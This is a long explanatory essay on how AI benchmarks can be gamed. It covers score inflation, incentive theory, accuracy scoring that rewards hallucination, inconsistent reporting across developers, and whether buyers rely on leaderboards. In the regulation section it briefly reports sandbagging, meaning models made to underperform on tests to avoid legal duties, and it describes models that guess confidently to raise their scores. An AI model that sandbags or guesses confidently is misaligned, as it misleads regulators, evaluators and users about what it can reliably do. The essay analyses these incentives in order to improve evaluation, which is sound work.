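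Inflated scores do not always produce a wrong ranking. Suppose b = 1 again, with no start-up cost, and two developers have abilities of 1.2 and 1.0. If k = 1 for both, they score 2.2 and 2.0, so the developer with more ability still ranks first. This does not mislead a buyer who only wants to know which model is better, but it does mislead one who needs to know how good the model is. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025), which models contests in general, also finds that nobody has an advantage if both contestants cheat or neither does.

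The ranking fails when one developer is more reluctant to game the test than the other. If k = 4 for the abler developer and 1 for its rival, the abler one scores 1.45 and the rival 2.0. With the rival's k still at 1, the abler developer falls behind as soon as its own k exceeds 1.25. Its k might be higher because it has a reputation to protect, publishes its training data or disapproves of cheating. Wohnig and colleagues warn of a similar imbalance, in which well-resourced teams game the tests while more cautious researchers underreport their results.

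### Why agreement makes gaming more tempting

The more people rely on one test, the more a point on that test is worth. The model shows why wider reliance can increase the share of a score that reflects no real ability, even though higher stakes alone do not.

Suppose buyers are divided equally among ten tests. Real improvements raise a model's score on all ten, but memorising the answers to one test is little help on the other nine. Let a = 1, k = 1 and the total stakes be 3, so that a point on any one test is worth 0.3. The developer puts in 3 units of real effort, which count on every test, and 0.3 units of gaming on each test. Each score is 3.3, of which about 9% is empty. If all the buyers then agree to use the same test, real effort stays at 3 but gaming on that test rises to 3. The score is now 6, and half of it is empty. With m equally popular tests, the empty share is

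1/(1 + mk)

so dividing buyers among ten tests has the same effect on this share as making gaming ten times as costly.

Agreement removes one kind of gaming, because a developer cannot pick its favourite benchmark if every buyer asks for the same one. Buyers could also make gaming any single test less useful by agreeing on a large set of tests and insisting on results for all of them, though running so many would cost more.

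A crowded leaderboard makes gaming more tempting. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the first and tenth models on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. A few unearned points can therefore move a model past more rivals than before. They also found that models within 150 points of the Arena leader accounted for 70% of the usage they could observe on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. This does not show how much a higher rank increases sales, because customers may have chosen those models for their quality, regardless of rank.

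Regulation can also make benchmark scores matter more. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to play a significant part in showing that high-risk systems meet the EU AI Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But a high score can also bring extra legal duties, as it may for models with "systemic risk", so a developer might prefer a low one. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can program models to underperform on tests, a practice called sandbagging.

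### Does a popular test also get more scrutiny?

Defenders of shared tests can reply that cheating is riskier on a popular test. More researchers examine it, more rivals have a reason to expose cheating, and a developer caught gaming it would be more embarrassed. SWE-bench Verified attracted this kind of attention, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because of contamination.

In the model, scrutiny makes gaming harder by raising k, and outside audits could raise it further. But when buyers move from ten tests to one, k must rise tenfold to bring the empty share back down to 9%.

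Some evidence suggests that gaming has not overwhelmed the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of models' abilities from benchmarks that developers might be optimising for with estimates from other benchmarks. The differences were not much larger than those from random splits of the benchmarks, so there was no statistically significant evidence that developers optimised for particular tests or reported scores selectively. Random differences could still have hidden a modest amount of gaming. The comparison would also miss gaming that inflated scores on both sets equally.

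A test may also become popular faster than people scrutinise it. Esposito and Zhang argue that private benchmark makers spend too little on keeping their tests valid because they bear the full cost but get only part of the benefit. An outside researcher who spends months checking someone else's test has the same problem, since every buyer can use the findings but few will have paid for them.

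## The case that agreed tests narrow what gets built, even without cheating

Better audits and secret test questions might stop developers from gaming a benchmark, but they would not stop the benchmark from steering what developers build. A developer that works honestly to raise its score can neglect whatever the test leaves out. Economists had a theory of this problem long before AI companies competed on leaderboards, and one of its first examples was a dispute over how to pay schoolteachers.

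### Paying for one task when two matter

Around 1990, some reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents replied that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills well and teachers responded strongly to money, because a bonus changes how people divide their attention as well as making them work harder.

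Their clearest case is a homeowner who hires a builder and can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not how much care he takes. Suppose the builder is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and does not mind how he divides them between speed and care. Suppose also that the value of the job is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on care, so a job done without care is worthless. If the homeowner asks for 20 hours of each, the job is worth 20 × 20 = 400.

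Now the homeowner adds a bonus for speed. Every hour the builder moves from care to speed earns him more, and he loses nothing by moving it, so he moves them all. He may even work 45 hours instead of 40, but with no hours spent on care, the job is worth 45 × 0 = 0. The homeowner does best to offer no bonus.

Most tasks do not compete so completely. Suppose each extra unit of effort on the measured task is worth v to the employer but displaces d units of effort on the unmeasured task, each worth w. The employer's net gain from the extra unit is v − dw. A worker keeps adding effort until the next unit costs him as much as it pays, so the best reward per unit is equal to that net gain:

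r = v − dw

If v is $10, w is $8 and d is one half, the best reward is $6. If w, the value of the unmeasured work, rises to $20, the best reward falls to zero. But d can also be negative, because practice at one task may make the other easier. If d is minus one half and w is $8 again, the best reward rises to $14. An unreliable measure lowers the best reward further if the worker dislikes risk.

AI developers also have limited staff, computing power and time before a release, so work on a popular benchmark can displace other work. Whether it does depends on the abilities involved. Ren and colleagues found that many safety scores rise with general capability, which suggests that some abilities improve together. Rewarding a high coding score may therefore do little harm to a model's mathematics, but it could still displace work on a language that few customers speak.

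The theory fits the AI industry imperfectly. No single employer sets the reward for a benchmark score, and customers who dislike a model's unmeasured faults can stop paying for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, who gets weaker bonuses. A developer can divide work between teams this way, but the teams may still have to agree on how to train a single model.

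### How accuracy scores reward guessing

Answering questions and admitting ignorance are conflicting tasks. Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

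Such errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A model can learn spelling because it follows regular patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers can later train the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this.

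Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 50% chance of being right therefore earns 0.5 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance is worth making. If a wrong answer instead costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

which is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The 50% guess now earns 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so "I don't know" is the better answer.

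Two hypothetical models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. On an ordinary leaderboard, the cautious model declines the other 40 questions and scores 60, while the guessing model gets about ten more right and scores 70, despite giving 30 wrong answers. With the 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the cautious model still scores 60, but the guessing model scores 70 − 90 = −20. The guessing model's developer did not cheat by training it to do well under the published rules.

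Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a flawed answer. They therefore doubt that a few extra hallucination tests will help while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

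A later paper by the same team, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives evidence that caution lowers a model's score. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave wrong answers more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

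The team also tried a simple remedy on four then-leading models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice and declined to give a final answer if it judged that the two disagreed. Over 4,326 SimpleQA questions, this reduced errors in all four models but also reduced correct answers. A developer that adopted the remedy would have a more trustworthy model with a lower accuracy score.

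Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each benchmark question. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and hold back when there is one. When the team stated the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy.

These results show that the incentive exists, but not that developers have rejected better methods because of it. Training may also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer fluent, confident ones, and models learn to give such answers. Better benchmark scoring would not remove this second cause.

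### What current guessing rates show

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, already penalises guessing. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and declining to answer doesn't affect the score. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and non-answers.

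In early December 2026, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. These two figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, out of the 21% it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate was roughly 57%.

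Leading developers face much the same accuracy-based benchmarks, so scoring cannot fully explain why the rate ranges from 4% to more than half. Developers evidently have room to choose how cautious their models are, and more caution may not reduce accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. But GPT-6 Astra was a new model that probably knew more. If its knowledge had stayed the same, extra caution might still have reduced its number of correct answers, as it did in the SimpleQA experiment.

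Kalai and colleagues would also predict this fall if developers had begun to care about a test with a penalty. When the test appeared, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The firm later added the test to version 4.0 of its main index of model intelligence, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. But customer complaints could have had the same effect on developers, and nobody has separated the two causes.

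A model can have a high hallucination rate without guessing recklessly. If it answers every question and gets 60% right, all its failures are wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 100%, yet its net score is +20. This test deducts only one point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. Guessing at those odds may suit a quiz player but not someone checking a medicine dose. A model with a low rate may also know little, since it could reach 0% by declining every question.

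### How one method came to dominate

Guessing is a single habit that developers can work on once someone measures it. Koch and Peterson make a much larger claim in their history of AI, that benchmarks helped turn the whole field into a "monoculture". A later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes their evidence as archives, interviews with important figures and computational analysis covering 1956 to 2021.

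In their account, benchmarks and deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) strengthened each other. Benchmarks rewarded accurate predictions, which large neural networks were unusually good at making. But these networks were hard to understand, so researchers could not easily judge a new system by studying how it worked. They relied more on the score, which again favoured large networks, and the field reorganised itself around making models bigger.

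Koch and Peterson argue that this discouraged work on other approaches and kept AI from overcoming old weaknesses, such as systems that nobody can explain, ethical harms and heavy energy use. An accuracy score measures none of these, so their complaint is the same as Holmstrom and Milgrom's, applied to a whole science.

The history makes this plausible, but we have no AI field that developed without benchmarks to compare it with. Cheaper computing power, larger datasets and company money also favoured big networks. Researchers may also have converged on deep learning because it worked better than the alternatives, in which case many would have chosen it under any system of evaluation.

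A separate 2021 study by Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster examined which datasets about 130 research communities, each working on one task, used as benchmarks in tens of thousands of papers. In a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, Koch reports that many communities concentrated on a few datasets and that this concentration had increased since 2015. Communities created datasets for their own tasks but tended to use ones borrowed from other tasks. Language researchers were an exception, creating more datasets and borrowing fewer.

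Koch thinks the reasons are partly financial, since a very good dataset can cost millions of dollars, and partly social. A researcher may know of a dataset that suits the problem better but still use the famous one so that others will take the paper seriously. Datasets created by about a dozen institutions accounted for at least half of all use.

Koch also told AIhub that the study measured the risk of distorted research and did not show that any distortion had occurred. A few good datasets might serve a community better than many poor ones. The counts predate the release of ChatGPT, so they describe academic research better than today's competition between companies.

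### Ideas that no benchmark rewards yet

Some ideas turn out to be useful for something their inventors never considered. Biologists call a similar process exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another. Jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals, for instance, became part of the middle ear. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that research works this way too and that reliance on benchmarks imposes an "exaptation tax". An idea can become useful in a new way only if someone keeps working on it, and few people can work for years on something that scores badly.

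Sensible choices by individual laboratories could add up to a collective loss. Suppose ten laboratories each have an unusual idea with a one-in-ten chance of becoming important within ten years. If all ten pursue their ideas, and the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one becomes important is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if funders judge every laboratory by this year's score, each has good reason to drop its idea and improve the standard method instead. If all ten do so, the chance falls to zero.

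Established methods also have a head start, because researchers have spent years tuning them, writing software for them and learning which settings work. According to Lotfi and colleagues, anyone with a new approach has to repeat much of this work before a fair comparison is possible. They give the example of machine translation, where researchers had tried neural networks by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until faster computers, more data and better training methods allowed neural systems to compete.

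Another example is the LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber also published in 1997. Researchers were moving to support vector machines, a rival method that did better on the benchmarks of the day. The LSTM attracted little attention for years but later powered voice assistants.

These cases show that a poor early score can be a bad guide to an idea's future, but they do not show that benchmarks caused the delay. Neural networks in the 1990s lacked the computing power and data they needed, so their success might have come just as late without benchmarks. Every idea in these examples survived, and a benchmark even helped revive interest in neural networks when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

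Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas researchers abandoned. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite evidence that the variety of topics in AI research has stagnated, though they accept that computing costs, the structure of the industry and convergence on effective methods contributed. The comparison is a reason to keep some variety in research, but funders cannot use it to work out how much to spend on that variety.

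People who make this case worry more about safety benchmarks than ability benchmarks. A benchmark for recognising birds has clear right answers because people can agree on whether a photograph contains a bird, but they do not agree on what makes a model safe, fair or aligned with human values. Several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, except in special cases. If developers judge their models by an early safety benchmark, they may improve steadily on one definition while research into better ones loses support. Advocates of a race to the top on safety would need to revise their tests as understanding improves.

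### Whose questions are on the test

Somebody has to choose a benchmark's questions and decide which answers count as right. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that these choices carry the values of the people who make them, and that those values are hard to see because benchmarks appear neutral. They cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks in which several had too many questions about men and Western places. Most popular benchmarks for language models test only English, and many tests in other languages are translations or adaptations of English ones.

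They argue that the consequences follow from cost. Suppose a developer can buy training data about either European or East African history, and most questions on the main benchmark are about Europe. The East African data costs money and adds almost nothing to the score, so the developer buys the European data. The model then gets a high mark for "world knowledge", and customers in Kenya have no warning that it has little information about their country.

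Values also shape a benchmark when it measures a matter of judgement. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark, relies on an automated service called Perspective API to decide which sentences are hateful or toxic. Many researchers adopted the service's judgements as the standard, although it had known biases. A developer that trained its model to score well would have adopted those judgements too, perhaps without discussing them.

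Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that ordinary, defensible decisions by many people can add up to injustice. They apply four of her categories of oppression to benchmarks:

- *Exploitation*: many researchers work to raise scores, but rich companies are best placed to turn the results into products and prestige.
- *Marginalisation*: researchers who cannot afford the computing power, or who work on neglected languages, get little recognition.
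- *Powerlessness*: skilled researchers compete under rules that they had no part in setting, and the public has to take the scores on trust.
- *Cultural imperialism*: one group's idea of a good answer becomes the standard for everyone.

The evidence that the questions are biased is stronger than the evidence about the effects of that bias. The paper does not measure how much data developers left out because a benchmark gave no credit for it, and a company with many customers in Kenya would have a reason to buy the East African data anyway. Some readers will find "oppression" too strong a word for a researcher's lack of influence over a leaderboard, but the argument about cost does not depend on that word.

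More questions about East Africa would reduce the bias, and developers would then have a reason to buy the data. Branford and Kraft doubt that this is enough if the same institutions still decide what a good answer is. Their objection is stronger for questions on which communities may disagree, such as what counts as an insult, than for factual ones, such as the date of a Kenyan election.

### What would steer developers instead

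Defenders can accept much of this and still ask what would replace benchmarks. Researchers and companies cannot work on everything, so something will always influence what they choose. Before DARPA's tests, presenters' body language was one influence, and the field went through cycles of excitement and disappointment.

A score also lets outsiders recognise good work. Koch told AIhub that perhaps five graduate students might be able to read a certain paper, study its code and judge it in detail, while a benchmark makes its contribution clear to everyone else. Without published scores, outsiders would probably rely more on a laboratory's reputation, which would favour the elite institutions that Branford and Kraft worry about over a small, little-known team with a good result.

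The narrow focus also produced results. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* credits the monoculture with "breakneck progress", and Koch and Peterson say it challenges the belief that science needs free exploration to advance. Progress in a narrow field can also spread. Researchers working on machine translation developed the attention mechanism, which lets a model weigh the relevance of different parts of its input. It became central to modern language models, and Lotfi and colleagues link it to AlphaFold's success with proteins. They credit the variety of communities within AI for this, but translation was also one of the fields that used shared tests most heavily.

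Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken the reward is hard to follow in a market. A school can pay its teachers a fixed salary, but nobody can do the same for AI companies. They would still compete for sales and investment if every leaderboard closed, perhaps through impressive demonstrations or user numbers, which also omit a great deal.

Another remedy from the same theory is to measure what the first test leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that contracts for commercial buildings often reward punctuality, while contracts for home improvements rarely do. They suggest this is because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, so the builder cannot save time by being careless. Penalising wrong answers does something similar for language models, and tests written by speakers of neglected languages could cover other gaps.

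That remedy works only for faults that someone has already noticed and can measure. For ideas whose value nobody can yet test, Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but add other routes to publication and funding. A conference might rank papers once by benchmark results and once by novelty, then accept the best from each list. It could also draw lots between papers of nearly equal merit. They admit they cannot tell which neglected ideas are breakthroughs, so they propose to support such work for a limited time and then check the results.

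## Whether AI developers share yardsticks, and whether buyers rely on them

The arguments for and against shared benchmarks both assume that AI developers report results on the same tests and that buyers act on those results. If every developer reported different tests, there would be no common measure for settling disputes, and no single test that every developer had a reason to game. If buyers ignored the results, developers would gain little from a higher score.

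### Which tests developers report

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. Seven are American or European developers and four are Chinese. The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model. Another 27 models came with no benchmark results.

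A few tests were much more popular than the rest. To rank them, Baack and colleagues multiply the number of developers that used a test by the number of releases it appeared in, and take the square root. This stops a company with dozens of releases from making its favourite test look popular. A test that nine developers each used for four models scores √(9 × 36) = 18, while one that a single developer used for 36 models scores 6. The top three were AIME 2025 (from an American mathematics competition for school pupils), GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

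Even AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, so two random announcements would both include it only about 22% of the time. The tenth most common test appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%. Chinese and western developers also favoured different tests. MMMU, which asks university-level questions about images, was the second most popular test among western developers and the 30th among Chinese developers.

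The 63.2% figure can make the situation look worse than it is, because it counts obscure and famous tests equally. Suppose ten developers all report the same five tests, and each adds nine that nobody else uses. Then 90 of the 95 tests, or about 95%, are each used by only one developer, yet anyone can compare all ten developers on the other five. Some of the 139 models also produce images, audio or video, and need different tests from a model that writes text.

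Developers do not always agree on what a shared test measures. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have presented it as a test of reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". An engineer can still compare two LiveCodeBench scores whatever the label, but a reader who trusts the labels may think one model is better at reasoning and another at coding when both scores come from the same test.

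Benchmark authors increasingly work for companies. Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors came from industry and 39.0% from universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers made 36 of the benchmarks, wholly or in part, and reported their own models' scores on them. OpenAI made ten of the benchmarks it used.

None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety or social bias, so developers were not advertising such scores. This counts against the hope that shared tests will make developers compete on safety. However, developers usually put safety results in model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany a release, and Baack and colleagues did not include these. Developers may therefore have more tests in common than appear in their announcements. The study also covers only one year, so it cannot show whether developers' choices are converging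 or diverging.

Finding errors in a test does not seem to deter developers from using it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came after that report, though its use would probably have grown anyway because the exam was new that year.

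### Why the same test can give different scores

Developers that report scores on the same benchmark may not have run the same test. In early September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models within days of one another and published scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored highest at 75.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 67.4%. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that these scores did not come from one controlled experiment, although they look like a leaderboard.

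Each company ran its own model and took many of its rivals' scores from elsewhere. Google and Meta said their rivals' DeepSWE scores came from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's table repeated whole rows of figures that Anthropic had published. Marie does not object to quoting a published score if the conditions match. But a company may test its new model with the latest harness and the highest settings, while its rivals' scores come from older or cheaper runs.

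The announcements also disagreed about models that were already on the market. OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench both test whether a model can carry out tasks with ordinary computer software:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

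Anthropic and Meta both report a higher AutomationBench score for Opus 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's. But a reader who took the Opus 5 score from Anthropic and the GPT-5.6 Sol score from Meta would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was almost 20 points better. The companies may have used different benchmark versions, tools, time limits or scoring rules.

The harness and the effort setting are two reasons for such differences. Users of many models can choose how much reasoning the model does before answering. More effort usually raises both the score and the cost.

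The number of attempts matters even more. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on any one try, and its tries are independent. If the evaluator allows one try, the model's expected score is 60%. If the evaluator allows five tries and counts a task as solved when any of them works, it is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

and if all five must work, it is

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

Real results vary less, because a model tends to solve easy tasks and fail hard ones on every attempt. Still, comparing two scores on the same benchmark is of little use unless the evaluators counted attempts in the same way.

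A developer may also test a whole service rather than a model alone. A coding assistant, for instance, can include tools for searching code, tracking earlier steps and retrying after an error. If it outscores a rival's model that was tested without such tools, the difference may come from the tools. That comparison may suit a customer buying the whole assistant, but not one who wants to put the model into its own software.

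### Tests that outsiders cannot run

Some launch posts include scores on tests that nobody outside the company has seen. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives several examples. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and did not explain what was in the test. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 with its own previous model on an internal coding test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, highlighted scores on its own CursorBench when it announced its Composer 2.5 model in May.

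These examples do not show how fast the practice is growing. The closest thing to a count is the list of 36 benchmarks that developers helped make, more than half of which came out in 2025. But those are not necessarily secret, since a company can publish its own tests.

Developers have some good reasons to make their own tests. Rivals cannot train on a secret test, and public ones quickly stop being useful. After OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to Ganhotra, the best score on the public part of that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A company may therefore measure its own progress better with an internal test, but it cannot use that test to settle a dispute with a rival that has no access to it. Ganhotra wants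 companies to publish an audit trail for internal tests as well as public ones.

### Firms that test everyone's models

Independent firms can avoid some of these problems by testing every company's models themselves. Two of the best known are Artificial Analysis, which runs models on fixed tasks, and Arena, which asks people which answers they prefer.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. In the largest knowledge-work test, each model works on simulated business projects in the firm's own harness, with no internet access and a limit of 500 steps per task. The firm generally counts only a model's first attempt at a question, and for several tests it averages three or five runs.

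The firm treats models equally but does not run them all with identical settings. Reasoning models may write as much as their developers allow, and developers can recommend a setting for how random their models' answers are. Companies with models in the index also supply some of the graders. In the business projects, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the work, including that of rival models. The firm uses all three to reduce any bias towards models from the same family.

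Any such index also depends on how much each test counts. Suppose one model scores 12 points higher than another on coding, 10 points lower on general ability, and the same on everything else. Its lead in the index is

0.25 × 12 − 0.25 × 10 = 0.5 points

A hospital that never writes software would do better with the other model. Artificial Analysis publishes the separate results, so buyers can apply their own weights. But buyers who see only the total in a headline will miss the difference.

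The firm publishes its benchmarks for free and sells private custom reports, according to Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis*, a summary of an interview with the firm's founders. It also had early backing from AI Grant, a programme run by the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Latent Space (2026), another summary of an interview with the founders, reports that the firm runs "mystery shopper" checks on publicly available models. These checks could catch a developer that gives evaluators a better version of a model than its customers get.

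Artificial Analysis has also had to keep changing its tests. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes version 4.0, an average of ten benchmarks on which the leading model, GPT-5.2, scored 51. By late October 2026 the firm had moved to version 5. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable, so each change makes progress harder to track. But if the firm kept the old tests, developers would have longer to train for them and the best models would saturate them.

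In his newsletter article *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that developers know how to raise a score, though doing so is expensive, but nobody has an equally clear method for making a meaningful test of the best models. He thinks people underrate how hard independent evaluation is. According to 4o4 AI's summary of an earlier article, he also objects to using the index, a single combined score, to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, because it hides which abilities the models have and can differ from their performance in real use.

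Arena, by contrast, turns millions of users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, then, ignoring ties, the chance that a voter prefers it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 10 points means voters prefer the higher model about 51% of the time, and a lead of 150 points raises this to about 70%. A model can therefore rank several places above another without most users noticing a difference. The votes also measure which answers people like, and these may not be the correct ones.

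Arena began as a university project in 2023 and started selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, though the chief executive acknowledged that this depended on customer usage and was not recurring income. In October 2026 investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, nearly double the January figure, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). By then Arena had added measures of factual accuracy and performance on longer tasks. It also launched an "Alignment Index", which measures how far AI departs from human values in real use.

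Arena's customers therefore include the developers it ranks. Sacra reports that they can pay to test models before release on the same platform that produces the public rankings. Arena has a strong reason to stay neutral, because developers would gain little from ranking high on a leaderboard nobody trusted. When it was called LMArena, the company promised that commercial needs would never come before community trust. But it also has a reason to avoid upsetting its largest customers. These payments do not show that any customer has bought a better rank, though private testing may give developers other advantages.

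### What buyers do with the scores

Most of the evidence about buyers comes from asking them. In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people living in the United States, eight of whom worked on products. A software developer among them said they had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. Interviewees working on products and policy often made their own tests or had people try the model, because public benchmarks did not resemble the work they had in mind. A medical AI researcher said multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to how models performed in clinical settings.

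Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools at an American hospital, none of which performed as well as their accuracy scores had led people to expect.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers at larger companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Their report, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, found that companies increasingly used outside benchmarks such as LM Arena, now called Arena, to decide which models to consider, but still relied on their own tests and staff feedback. One buyer said, "It's hard to pick without really trialing things". According to Data Phoenix's summary of the firm's previous survey, business leaders judged models by internal tests regardless of how they did on external ones.

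Andreessen Horowitz had a financial interest in this finding. The firm co-led a $100 million investment in LM Arena (Wiggers, 2025, *LM Arena, the organization behind popular AI leaderboards, lands $100M*) less than three weeks before it published the survey. The finding may still be true, and the interviews by Hardy and colleagues support it, but the survey is weak evidence of how much benchmarks matter to buyers in general.

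A later survey points to other influences. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 large companies, and 65% said they preferred established suppliers' products when available, citing trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with existing systems. Executives also said they used Anthropic's models for software development because the models had improved rapidly, but they could have learned of the improvements from benchmarks, their own trials or colleagues. Andreessen Horowitz disclosed that it had invested in OpenAI, one of the suppliers in the survey, and that the sample was not random.

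If most buyers use scores to draw up a shortlist and then run trials, a small error at the top of a leaderboard does little harm. Suppose a hospital tries the top five models. A model that reaches third place through gaming may waste some of the hospital's time, but it will probably fail the trial. The greater danger is that it pushes the best model for the hospital from fifth place to sixth, so the hospital never tries it. Developers would therefore gain most from gaming near the shortlist's cutoff, where a point or two decides whether a buyer considers their model.

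Buyers who skip the trials and choose the top model take a larger risk. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that in 12 of 14 benchmarks, the results could not distinguish the top model from at least one other. In seven, luck had probably inflated the top model's score by more than one point. The leaderboards could therefore identify a group of good models more reliably than a single best one.

Records of what customers use would be better evidence than surveys. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Demand varied enormously, and some models had no users. The model that processed the most text from users was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most expensive on the service, so customers were not simply choosing the cheapest. Neither this usage pattern nor the later link between Arena ratings and OpenRouter usage shows whether customers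 relied on the scores.

No study seems to have separated the effect of benchmark scores on purchases from the effects of quality, price and publicity, which usually change together when a new model comes out. There is even less evidence about investment. Hardy and colleagues interviewed only one venture capitalist, and investors' funding of Arena does not show that they use its rankings to choose between AI developers.

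Changes to an index could provide a better test. When Artificial Analysis replaces the benchmarks in its index, some existing models rise in the ranking and others fall, although the models have not changed. Researchers could check whether customers then move to the models that rose. If they did, and prices had stayed the same, the new ranking would be the most likely reason.

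## How much gaming distorts scores and rankings

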